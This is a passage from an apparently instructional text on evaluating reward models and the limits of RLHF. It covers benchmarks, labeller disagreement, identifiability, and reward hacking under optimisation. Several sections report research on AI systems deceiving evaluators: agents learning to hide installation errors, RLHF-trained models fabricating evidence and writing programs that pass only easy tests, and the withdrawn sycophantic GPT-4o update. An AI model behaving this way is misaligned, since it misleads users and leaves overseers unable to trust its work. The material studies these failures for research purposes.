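When people have ranked several responses to a prompt, testers often use a *rank correlation*. Kendall's version, for $k$ responses without ties, is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{k(k-1)/2},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs that the model and the people put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1, and it is pairwise accuracy on a different scale: an accuracy of 70% corresponds to a $\tau$ of 0.4. Like accuracy, it ignores the gaps.

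Kendall's $\tau$ also gives every pair equal weight. If people rank four responses A, B, C, D from best to worst, a model that swaps A with B and a model that swaps C with D both have a $\tau$ of 0.67, but only the second gives A the highest score. For a developer who plans to use best-of-$n$, a more direct measure is the share of prompts on which the best response gets the highest score. With four responses per prompt, random guessing would get 25% on this measure.

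Picking the best of four responses is harder than ordering a pair, because the model has to score the best response above all three others. If it orders 90% of these pairs correctly, it picks the best response on 70% to 90% of prompts. The figure is 70% if every mistake falls on a different prompt, and 90% if the model gets all three pairs wrong on each prompt where it makes a mistake.

Reward models that are good at picking the best response can be bad at ranking responses. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports rank correlations on IF-RewardBench, which tests how well responses follow instructions. A Skywork-V2 reward model that does very well on the best-of-four test described below averaged only 0.133, which without ties would mean ordering about 57% of pairs correctly. The paper's own system, a language-model judge that follows a written procedure and looks up checklists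 or runs checks as needed, averaged 0.524, or about 76% of pairs.

### Which comparisons to test on

The easiest test data to obtain are held-out pairs from the same source as the training data. Testing on them shows whether the model has learned to predict the labellers' choices or has only memorised them. The developer should hold out whole prompts, because two pairs from the same prompt often share a response. But the held-out labels have the same biases as the training labels, such as the preference for copied sentences in Ziegler and colleagues' study.

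A public benchmark lets developers compare models from different teams, and its builders have usually checked the labels. Its prompts may leak into training data, though. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that the makers of a popular reward model in the original Skywork series removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts. The responses in a benchmark also come from other language models, which may make different mistakes from the policy the developer wants to train.

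On-policy responses avoid that mismatch because they come from the policy being trained. They are the most relevant test data but also the most expensive, because people have to label new responses and the labels go out of date as the policy changes.

### How much labellers agree

If 70% of people prefer the first of two responses, no model can correctly predict a random person's choice on that pair more than 70% of the time. Over a dataset, the highest possible accuracy is the average of $\max(p, 1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer the first response. This ceiling can be low. Even the gold reward would agree with only 66.4% of the randomly drawn labels in Aouad and colleagues' experiment.

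A good model can predict a labeller's choice more often than two labellers agree with each other, although developers sometimes treat the labellers' agreement rate as the ceiling on the model's accuracy. With a 70–30 split on every pair, two random labellers agree 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), while a model that always predicts the majority is right 70% of the time. If labellers instead all agree on 16% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, their agreement rate is also 58%, but so is the ceiling. A single agreement rate therefore gives only a range for the ceiling, and the developer needs several labels per pair to narrow it.

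Disagreement is common in two public datasets with repeated labels. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that in MultiPref, where several people compared the same two responses, labellers took opposite sides on 45.6% of examples. If four people judged each pair and nobody called a tie, the ceiling on agreement would be about 89% with every disagreement split three to one, and 77% with every disagreement split evenly. In HelpSteer2, where people rated single responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4, the ratings differed by at least two points on 43.5% of examples, and 24.3% received both low and high ratings. Gaps that wide suggest real differences of opinion as well as carelessness. MultiPref labellers agreed much more about harmlessness, where they were fully consistent on 87.1% of examples.

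### RewardBench and RM-Bench

Benchmark builders can avoid this ceiling by using pairs with a checkable right answer. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) did so in March 2024 with *RewardBench*, the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, often with a definite reason for the choice, such as a bug or a false statement in the rejected response. A model gets an item right if it scores the chosen response higher. The items cover ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

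Models soon came close to the maximum. INF-ORM, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, had a reported score of 95.0%, and Stanford AIMS Lab now marks the benchmark as saturated on its *RewardBench* page.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) identifies a different weakness in the early benchmarks, which often paired a chosen response from a strong language model with a rejected one from a weak model. A reward model could therefore succeed by recognising the strong model's style. For most of RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote both responses. For chat, the researchers used a jailbreak prompt to make it insert factual errors into correct answers, and people checked the results. For maths and code, they sampled several answers and used known solutions or unit tests to find a right one and a wrong one. The safety prompts test for both refusing harmless requests and helping with dangerous ones.

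They then produced each response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing each version of the correct response with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. *Normal accuracy* covers the three where both responses have the same style. *Easy accuracy* covers the three where the correct response has the more elaborate style, and *hard accuracy* covers the three where the wrong response has the more elaborate style.

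In one of their examples, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to an incorrect version that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". A longer version of the wrong answer got 4.66. Although a lead of 0.01 is practically a coin toss, the first comparison counts as a full success when accuracy is measured.

In 2024, leading models averaged about 70% on RM-Bench, and Skywork-Reward, one of the best, scored 46.6% on hard comparisons, worse than guessing. The average can hide this bias. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces a table in which LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and InternLM2-20B-Reward average 71.0% and 72.1% but score 45.5% and 62.8% on hard comparisons. The best model in the table, an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2 trained on 40 million pairs, averages 96.0% and scores 93.5% on hard comparisons, so RM-Bench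 is now close to saturation too.

### RewardBench 2

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, Ai2's harder successor to RewardBench, from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users of chat models. They checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common evaluations of language models. Most items have one right response and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right one highest.

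| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response right | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors | Two language models judged each response and had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program tested each response |
| Maths | 183 | It reaches the correct result | Majority vote, then a check by hand |
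| Safety | 450 | It helps or refuses as appropriate | Rubrics, then a check by hand |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the actual prompt, not a slightly altered one | They checked the method but not every item |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers | A check by hand |

Ties is the only part of the benchmark whose scoring takes the size of the gaps between scores into account. For a question such as "Name a color of the rainbow", every correct answer should score above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. If "red" scores 3.0, "green" 2.8 and a wrong answer 1.0, the model meets both conditions. If "red" scores 5, "green" 2 and the wrong answer 1, it fails the second.

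The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one instruction-following prompt affects it about three times as much as one Focus prompt. Some papers omit a domain, as *EnGRICH* (2026) does with Ties, so their averages aren't comparable with the official ones. In Malik and colleagues' results, LMUnit-Llama3.1-70B leads Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B by 80.5 to 78.4 across all six domains, but trails by 78.5 to 79.5 without Ties.

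Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the top score in their 2025 results, 84.1. It reached 98.4 on Focus and 96.7 on Safety but only 66.3 on precise instruction following. INF-ORM scored 76.5, compared with 95.0 on the first RewardBench. In June 2026, Chen and colleagues reported 85.0 for their judge, and 86.0 when it also had material specific to each item, such as constraints to check. Most other systems don't get such material. Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which collects published results, lists 86.5 for the Skywork model with 40 million training pairs and 92.1 for an unnamed model. Sampling error alone is about one point on such a score, so the order of the named leaders is uncertain.

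These benchmarks mostly measure whether a reward model recognises correct answers, rather than whether it agrees with human feedback. *Diffusion Reward Models* compares the same models on RewardBench 2 and on PPE Preference, a test based on people's own preferences. QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 76.7 on RewardBench 2 and 52.3 on PPE Preference, where guessing gets about 50. Starling-RM-34B, which led the first RewardBench at its launch, scored 45.5 on RewardBench 2 and 62.8 on PPE Preference. Developers therefore can't tell from RewardBench 2 alone whether a model predicts what people prefer.

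### Are the benchmark's best models calibrated?

In May 2026, Thies, Bengs and colleagues measured the calibration of the Bradley–Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard in *Calibrated Preference Learning*. They left out the Ties subset because its prompts don't have four responses with one right answer. For every other prompt, they used the Plackett–Luce model to turn a reward model's four scores into each response's probability of being the best. They pooled these probabilities across prompts, sorted them into ten equal bins and computed the expected calibration error (ECE).

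Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. Calibration correlated most strongly with the overall leaderboard score, but imperfectly, so a model can rank well on one and poorly on the other. Among the domains, the correlation was strongest for Focus and Safety and weakest for maths and precise instruction following. The researchers suggest that quality is a matter of degree in Focus and Safety, whereas a small slip in maths can make the whole answer wrong, so confidence is a poorer guide to correctness there.

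Part of the correlation may come from how ECE is calculated. A model that puts almost all of its probability on one of the four responses has an ECE of about half its failure rate, or 0.10 if it is right on 80% of prompts. For very confident models, then, ECE largely reflects accuracy. The least confident model, which gives each response 25%, has an ECE of zero but does no better than chance.

The study is also limited as evidence about human feedback. RewardBench 2 has one right answer per prompt, so a model that correctly predicts a 70–30 split among people would look underconfident if the right answer is always the one the majority prefers. The paper's appendix gives the probability formula as each score divided by the sum of the four scores, without the exponentials that Bradley–Terry rewards need. This may be shorthand, but if the researchers used the raw scores, the results don't measure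 the calibration of the probabilities the models learned to predict.

### What to report

No single measure is enough, so a developer could proceed as follows.

1. Before training, set aside whole prompts with all their comparisons. A thousand independent pairs measure an accuracy of 70% to within about three percentage points.
2. Have several people label some of these pairs, and estimate the highest attainable accuracy and the irreducible loss.
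3. On the held-out pairs, report accuracy, loss and ECE together, with each pair entered in both orders for the ECE. Add the Brier score if careless labels are likely. Give the loss alongside 0.693, the result of guessing, and the irreducible loss from step 2.
4. If the accuracy is good but the loss is poor, rescale the scores using half of the held-out prompts and measure again on the other half.
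5. On a public benchmark, report each domain separately, state how ties count, and check the training data for overlapping prompts. On RM-Bench, give the hard accuracy as well as the average.
6. Sample several responses per prompt from the policy that the reward model will train, and have people rank them. Report the rank correlation and how often the top-scoring response is the one people ranked first, and repeat the test as the policy changes.

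## Checking what a perfect fit leaves open

A reward model can be wrong even if it predicts people's choices as well as any reward can and the developer has unlimited comparisons to check it against. Other rewards may predict the same choices but favour different behaviour. The choices may also not reflect what people want, because people couldn't see everything that mattered or because different people want different things.

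### Rewards that predict the same feedback

The robot in the earlier example loses 1 point per step and starts five steps from its goal. A second reward keeps that penalty but also adds 1 point for every step that brings the robot closer and subtracts 1 point for every step that takes it further away. Every complete route to the goal scores exactly 5 points more under the second reward, because the robot has to reverse any detour before it arrives. The two rewards therefore predict the same choices between complete routes, and no number of such comparisons can distinguish them. They also agree on the best route, so a developer who only wants that route doesn't need to know which reward is right.

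Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this observation into a general test. Let $f(r)$ be the feedback that a reward $r$ would produce with unlimited data, and let $g(r)$ be whatever the developer wants to compute from the reward, usually the best policy. A perfect fit means that $f(\hat r) = f(r^*)$. The fit is good enough for its purpose if, for every pair of rewards,

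$$f(\hat r) = f(r^*) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(\hat r) = g(r^*).$$

The *ambiguity* of the data is the set of rewards that fit it equally well. The *tolerance* of a use is the set of rewards that would serve that use as well as the true reward. Ambiguity does no harm if every reward that fits the data is also within the tolerance.

Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of complete trajectories with Bradley–Terry noise determine the reward except for changes like the robot's extra points, known as *potential shaping*, and the rewards of events that the agent can never reach. If people also compare fragments of any length, only the rewards of impossible events remain open. In both cases, all the rewards that fit lead to the same best policies in that environment.

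The proof works only if people make mistakes at the rate Bradley–Terry predicts. The share of people who choose the better trajectory then shows how much higher its reward is. If people never made mistakes, their choices would reveal only how the trajectories rank.

### Three cases where the best policy stays open

Knox and colleagues allow only comparisons between clips of equal length. They prove that the partial return model, which compares clips by their total reward, can then leave the best policy undetermined in three cases.

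One is a task that ends on success. At −1 per step, every two-step clip of the robot has a total of −2. At +1 per step, every two-step clip has a total of +2. Both rewards predict an even split between any two clips. In general, adding a constant $c$ to the reward for each step adds $c$ times the clip's length to both totals, and the difference stays the same. But the two rewards favour opposite behaviour:

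| Reward per step | Reach the goal in 5 steps | Reach it in 20 steps | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −5 | −20 | Finish as quickly as possible |
| +1 | 5 | 20 | Never finish |

Knox and colleagues ran into this problem in grid worlds where an episode could end early. The partial return model did catastrophically badly unless they corrected for it, with both human and simulated preferences. Comparing clips of different lengths would reveal the constant. Between a one-step clip and a two-step clip, the −1 reward predicts that 73% of people will choose the shorter, while the +1 reward predicts that 73% will choose the longer. Skalse and colleagues allow such comparisons, which is why their more reassuring result is compatible with this one.

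People's choices can also fail to determine the best policy when they always choose the clip with the higher total reward. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing, where a loss is worth −10. If a win is worth 11, the gamble averages 0.5 and the agent should take it, but if a win is worth 9, the gamble averages −0.5 and the agent should refuse. In both cases, people who compare the outcomes will prefer a win to the safe action and the safe action to a loss, so their choices don't show whether the agent should gamble.

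Bradley–Terry noise would solve this in theory, but the evidence would be hard to collect. About 2 people in 100,000 would choose the safe outcome over a win worth 11, compared with 12 in 100,000 for a win worth 9. An identifiability theorem assumes unlimited data, but a real dataset could easily contain no such choices.

The last case involves the *discount factor* $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. If each clip is one step long, its reward arrives at $t=0$ and $\gamma$ has no effect on the comparison. But $\gamma$ can still affect what the agent should do. Suppose it can have 1 point now or 3 points in two steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the later reward is worth 2.43 and the agent should wait, while with $\gamma = 0.5$, it is worth 0.75 and the agent should take the 1 point now. The comparisons can't determine $\gamma$,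 so the developer has to set it some other way.

### Why a constant per prompt is harmless in chat

Human feedback leaves a chat reward model's scores undetermined in a similar way. People compare two answers to the same prompt, so scores of 1 and 3 fit their choices as well as 101 and 103 do. Adding a different constant $c(x)$ to the scores for each prompt $x$ wouldn't change any prediction.

In single-turn chat this does no harm, because the policy can't choose its prompt and each episode contains exactly one scored response. Adding $c(x)$ to the reward in the exact solution to the RLHF objective gives

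$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}\, e^{c(x)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y')/\beta}\, e^{c(x)/\beta}}.$$

The factor $e^{c(x)/\beta}$ is the same in every term, so it cancels. With scores of 101 and 103 and $\beta = 1$, the policy still gives the warm answer 88% of the time. Best-of-$n$ also stays the same, because the constant doesn't affect how the responses to a prompt are ranked.

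The constant does matter if the developer compares scores between prompts, for example by discarding every prompt whose best answer scores below 2. It can also matter in a long conversation or an agent's task, where the policy's actions affect how many turns follow. A constant added to every turn could reward the policy for prolonging the task, as with the robot.

### Narrowing down the candidates

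The simplest remedy for tasks that end early is to give every episode the same length. Suppose the robot always acts for 20 steps and loses 1 point for each step it spends away from the goal. Going straight to the goal scores −5, and staying away scores −20. If the developer adds 2 points to every step, the totals become 35 and 20, so going straight there still scores 15 points more. Knox and colleagues suspect that this problem partly explains why researchers so often give their tasks a fixed length. But many real tasks have no natural fixed length.

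The regret model is a more general solution. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited preferences based on regret always determine the best policies, with or without noise and even if the discount factor is unknown. In the gambling example, if the gamble is the right decision, people who judge by regret will prefer it to the safe action even when it loses. This guarantee depends on people judging the decision and not its result. Knox and colleagues think people can do either, and that training or interface design may influence which they do.

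A developer can also collect different data. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of feedback leaves less ambiguity than using either alone, unless one already contains all the information in the other. They warn that most sources have similar gaps within a single environment, and suggest collecting feedback in several. Asking people to choose between gambles rather than outcomes would reveal the relative sizes of rewards even if people made no mistakes.

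A perfect fit doesn't guarantee that the learned reward will work in a new environment. Suppose an action leads to result X or result Y with equal chance, and the developer learns only that its average reward is 2. Rewards of 4 for X and 0 for Y fit, and so do rewards of 0 for X and 4 for Y. If the action leads to X 90% of the time after deployment, its average reward is 3.6 under the first pair and 0.4 under the second. Skalse and colleagues show that, with this kind of ambiguity, the learned reward can have almost any average value wherever the new environment behaves differently. Demonstrations leave this ambiguity. Comparisons of trajectory fragments leave less of it because people see the results, but they give no information about events that were impossible during training.

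### When people see only part of what happened

The guarantees so far assume that people's choices follow the feedback model exactly. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no realistic model of human behaviour will be free of error. They are writing about demonstrations, but the same difficulty applies to comparisons, especially when people can't see everything they are judging.

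Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when the policy knows more than the person who judges it. A user of a chatbot doesn't see every web page it read, and a manager may see only the log of an agent's work. In their model, the person sees an observation $o$, forms a belief about what really happened, and judges the behaviour by its expected true reward under that belief:

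$$P(o_1 \succ o_2) = \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{belief}}[G \mid o_1] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{belief}}[G \mid o_2]\big),$$

where $G$ is the total true reward and the scale of the noise is set to 1. When each course of events always produces the same observation, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns this expected reward. It therefore trains the policy to do whatever looks best to the person.

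In one example, an agent can install software normally, install it with a command that hides error messages, or skip the installation. Suppose an attempt succeeds half the time, and the true rewards are 4 for success, −2 for a failure with a visible error, −3 for a hidden failure and 0 for skipping. When the log is silent, the person reading it thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it skipped the installation. The person therefore assigns a silent log an expected reward of −0.6.

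| What the agent does | Average true reward | Average reward as the person judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts it and shows errors | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Attempts it and hides errors | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Skips it | 0 | −0.6 |

Even if a reward model fits this person's choices perfectly, the policy will learn to hide errors. Hiding errors would stop increasing the policy's reward only if the person believed that at least two-thirds of silent logs concealed a failure. Lang and colleagues calculated the threshold for their own version of the example, and their simulated agent changed its behaviour exactly where they predicted.

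Lang and colleagues use the term *deceptive inflation* for a policy that looks better because it makes people overestimate it more than they would overestimate the best policy. The opposite problem is *overjustification*, in which the policy gives up true reward to stop people underestimating it. If the person is too suspicious of silent logs, for example, an agent may learn to print long reports of successful installations that the person doesn't want to read. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They also prove that, when observations are deterministic, a policy that is best by the person's judgement but not by true reward must show at least one of these problems. The result also applies to DPO, because DPO fits the same choices.

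They propose fixing this by including the person's beliefs in the feedback model. They tested the fix on four versions of their installation examples, using a simulated person whose beliefs they knew. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of them, while the adjusted method found it in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case did not determine the reward.

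The remaining ambiguity is a serious limit. In the example above, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had hidden errors, so the developer can't tell from the person's choices whether the two kinds of success deserve different rewards. A reward that greatly overvalues success with hidden errors can fit those choices as well as the true one. The developer must also know what people believe when they see each log, and these beliefs vary from person to person. Lang and colleagues prove that where the feedback does determine the reward, small mistakes about people's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the reward. People could also question the policy about what they couldn't see, but that requires a way to get truthful answers.

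### An experiment with misled evaluators

People can also miss visible errors because they lack the time to check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes this worse. They trained 7-billion-parameter language models on two tasks for which the researchers could determine the right answer. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

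For the questions, they trained one reward model on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they had too little human feedback to train a reward model, but they had noticed that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests. So they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

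They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
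| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models became more convincing but hardly more correct. Under the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed.

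Lack of effort doesn't explain the result either. Evaluators used the full three minutes on answers from both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 for the earlier ones). The trained models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

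The programming reward is a particularly clear example of a reward that agrees with people's judgements better than correctness does. Its correlation with those judgements was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person and another, while the correlation for correctness was only 0.49. A developer choosing between the programming reward and a reward for correctness would have made the wrong choice by picking the one that agreed better with feedback. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often.

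The question-answering results are weaker evidence than they first appear. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models were not given the passages at all, so they could score arguments only on how convincing they sounded. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text to both models, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. They did this only for the general reward and did not repeat the human study. They also found that the code had truncated about a third of the programming problems, but did not rerun that experiment.

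In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers defend their design. They point out that many developers shorten inputs to save computation, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source. On that reading, the experiment shows that RLHF can lead real people to accept more wrong answers when neither the policy nor the reward model has access to the facts, but it doesn't show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

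Possible remedies include giving evaluators more time, or help from other AI systems, which could criticise an answer or write tests for a program. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested such help on subtle, misleading errors. They also tried to detect wrong programs from their model's internal activity, but their detector did little better than guessing. A similar detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

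### When people disagree

Even people who see everything and make no mistakes may want different things. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A > B > C and 40% rank them B > C > A. A then beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C unanimously. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit nevertheless gives B the highest reward, at 1.55, with A at 1.24 and C at 0.

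*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains why. It proves that when every pair is equally common, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their average vote share against the others, a rule voting theorists call the *Borda count*. B averages 70% (40% against A and 100% against C), A averages 60% and C averages 20%. If $\beta = 1$ and the three answers start equally likely, the policy gives B 51% of the time and A 38%.

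The fit isn't perfect in this case, but no single reward can achieve a lower loss. Its loss is 0.560, compared with an irreducible loss of 0.449. The fitted reward predicts that 42% of people will prefer A to B, when 60% do. A reward that puts A first would have higher pairwise accuracy, agreeing with 73% of the labels instead of the fitted reward's 67%.

C affects whether A or B comes first, even though C itself comes last. A would come first if the data contained only A and B, or if raters compared A with B far more often than the other pairs. If everyone in the majority exploited this by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

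It's debatable whether B is the wrong answer, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of people rank A last. The right choice may depend on how strongly people feel, which comparisons can't show. Suppose one answer would give half of users 3 points and take 1 from the other half, for an average of 1. Another would give half of users 1 point and take 3 from the other half, for an average of −1. If users compare either answer with one worth 0 to everyone, the vote is 50–50. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that no method can always recover average benefit from pooled comparisons.

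One example of the danger is an assistant for college applicants whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The fitted reward would rank the grant information low, even though it matters enormously to a minority and only slightly inconveniences everyone else. Disagreement is less of a problem when it amounts to random variation of the same kind for every answer, because the fitted reward then usually ranks answers by their average value.

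To detect disagreement, the researchers propose *distributional preference learning*, which predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. In one version, each response has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A developer can then be cautious and rank responses by a low percentile. A response with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1 has a 1st percentile of −0.83, so it would rank below one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, whose 1st percentile is 0.53.

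They tested this on comparisons in which half the labels favoured helpfulness and half favoured harmlessness, with nothing in the data to mark which was which. They used GPT-3.5 to relabel half the data because the original prompts made it too easy to tell which standard applied. An ordinary reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on 25.1% of prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. Another version of the new method, which ranked answers by the 1st percentile, did so on 13.4%. Ranking by the mean instead gave 32.1%, so the improvement came from ranking cautiously. The 1st-percentile version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

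Caution suits a conflict between helpfulness and safety, but it would be a poor way to settle every disagreement. For example, it could suppress the grant information because users disagree about its value. The developer could instead predict the vote on each pair directly and then apply a different voting rule. A rule based on majority votes would choose A in the example with three answers. The developer still has to decide which rule is fair, and no rule can recover the strength of people's preferences from comparisons alone.

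### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, because it made the model *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

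The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

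Before release, the offline evaluations were generally positive, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It relied on the favourable results over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

This case is less controlled than the experiments above. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and published no figures separating the effect of the thumbs-up data from that of the other changes. It also did not report how well its reward models predicted feedback. But the account shows that developers who use user approval both to train a model and to test it can miss a fault that users find agreeable.

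OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy, giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, and allowing concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release even when user tests look good. It also planned to let users choose between several default personalities, since one default could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. More choice would help with differences in taste, but it could also let people choose the flattery the company was trying to remove. New tests also cover only the faults someone has thought to look for. Before this release, even the expert testers had focused more on the model's tone and style than on sycophancy.

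## How optimisation turns a small error into a large loss

Even if people judge well and their feedback determines the right reward, ordinary errors in fitting the reward model can still ruin a policy. The training loss averages these errors over the responses in the feedback data, so a large error on a rare response hardly changes it. Optimisation then makes the highest-scoring responses more probable, including any that score highest because the reward model overrates them.

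### One overrated response in a thousand

Take a prompt to which the reference policy gives one particular bad response with probability 0.001. Its true reward is 0, but the reward model gives it 10. The other responses have true rewards that range evenly from 0 to 5, and the reward model scores every one of them correctly. The average error over the reference policy's responses is therefore only 0.01. (With real text, it makes more sense to think of a kind of response, such as answers with an invented citation, because any particular long answer is far rarer than one in a thousand.)

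If the feedback pairs come from the reference policy, only 0.2% of them include the bad response, so the mistake lowers pairwise accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, the mistake raises the expected loss from 0.446 to 0.458. A test set of 1,000 pairs would include the bad response about twice on average, and about one such test set in seven would not include it at all.

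Best-of-$n$ picks the bad response whenever it turns up among the $n$ samples, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^n$.

| $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of picking the bad response | Average error | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 2.51 | 2.50 |
| 31 | 2.5 | 3.1% | 0.31 | 5.00 | 4.70 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 9.5% | 0.95 | 5.43 | 4.48 |
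| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | 6.3 | 8.16 | 1.84 |

Picking the best of more samples helps at first, because it finds better responses more often than it finds the bad one. The true reward peaks at $n = 31$. By $n = 1{,}000$ it is lower than it was without optimisation, although the learned reward has risen throughout. The reward model has not changed, and its average error on the reference policy's responses is still 0.01.

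The KL penalty in the RLHF objective doesn't reliably prevent this. With $\beta = 2$, the optimal policy gives the bad response 3% of the time and gets an average true reward of 3.34. With $\beta = 1$, it gives the bad response 43% of the time and averages 2.31, which is less than the reference policy gets, even though its KL divergence from that policy is only 2.6 nats. Best-of-31 has a slightly smaller divergence and averages 4.70. Best-of-$n$ does better because it uses only the order of the scores, while the penalised objective with $\beta = 1$ gives a response 148 times as much weight if it scores 10 as if it scores 5.

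In this example, the learned and true rewards have a correlation of 0.98 over the reference policy's responses. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines *reward hacking* as what happens when a proxy correlates with the true reward under the reference policy, but optimising it produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference. Best-of-1,000 meets that definition here.

### A bound on the damage

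A short calculation shows how much an error can grow. Let $e(y) = \hat r(y) - r^*(y)$ be the error on a response, let $\mu$ be the distribution of responses in the feedback data, and let $w(y) = \pi(y)/\mu(y)$ be the factor by which the policy has made a response more common. The average error on the policy's responses is then a weighted average over the data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,e(y) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[w\,e].$$

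The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product can't exceed the product of the two root-mean-square values. Therefore

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e^2]} \;=\; \sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu)}\;\cdot\;\text{RMS error on the data}.$$

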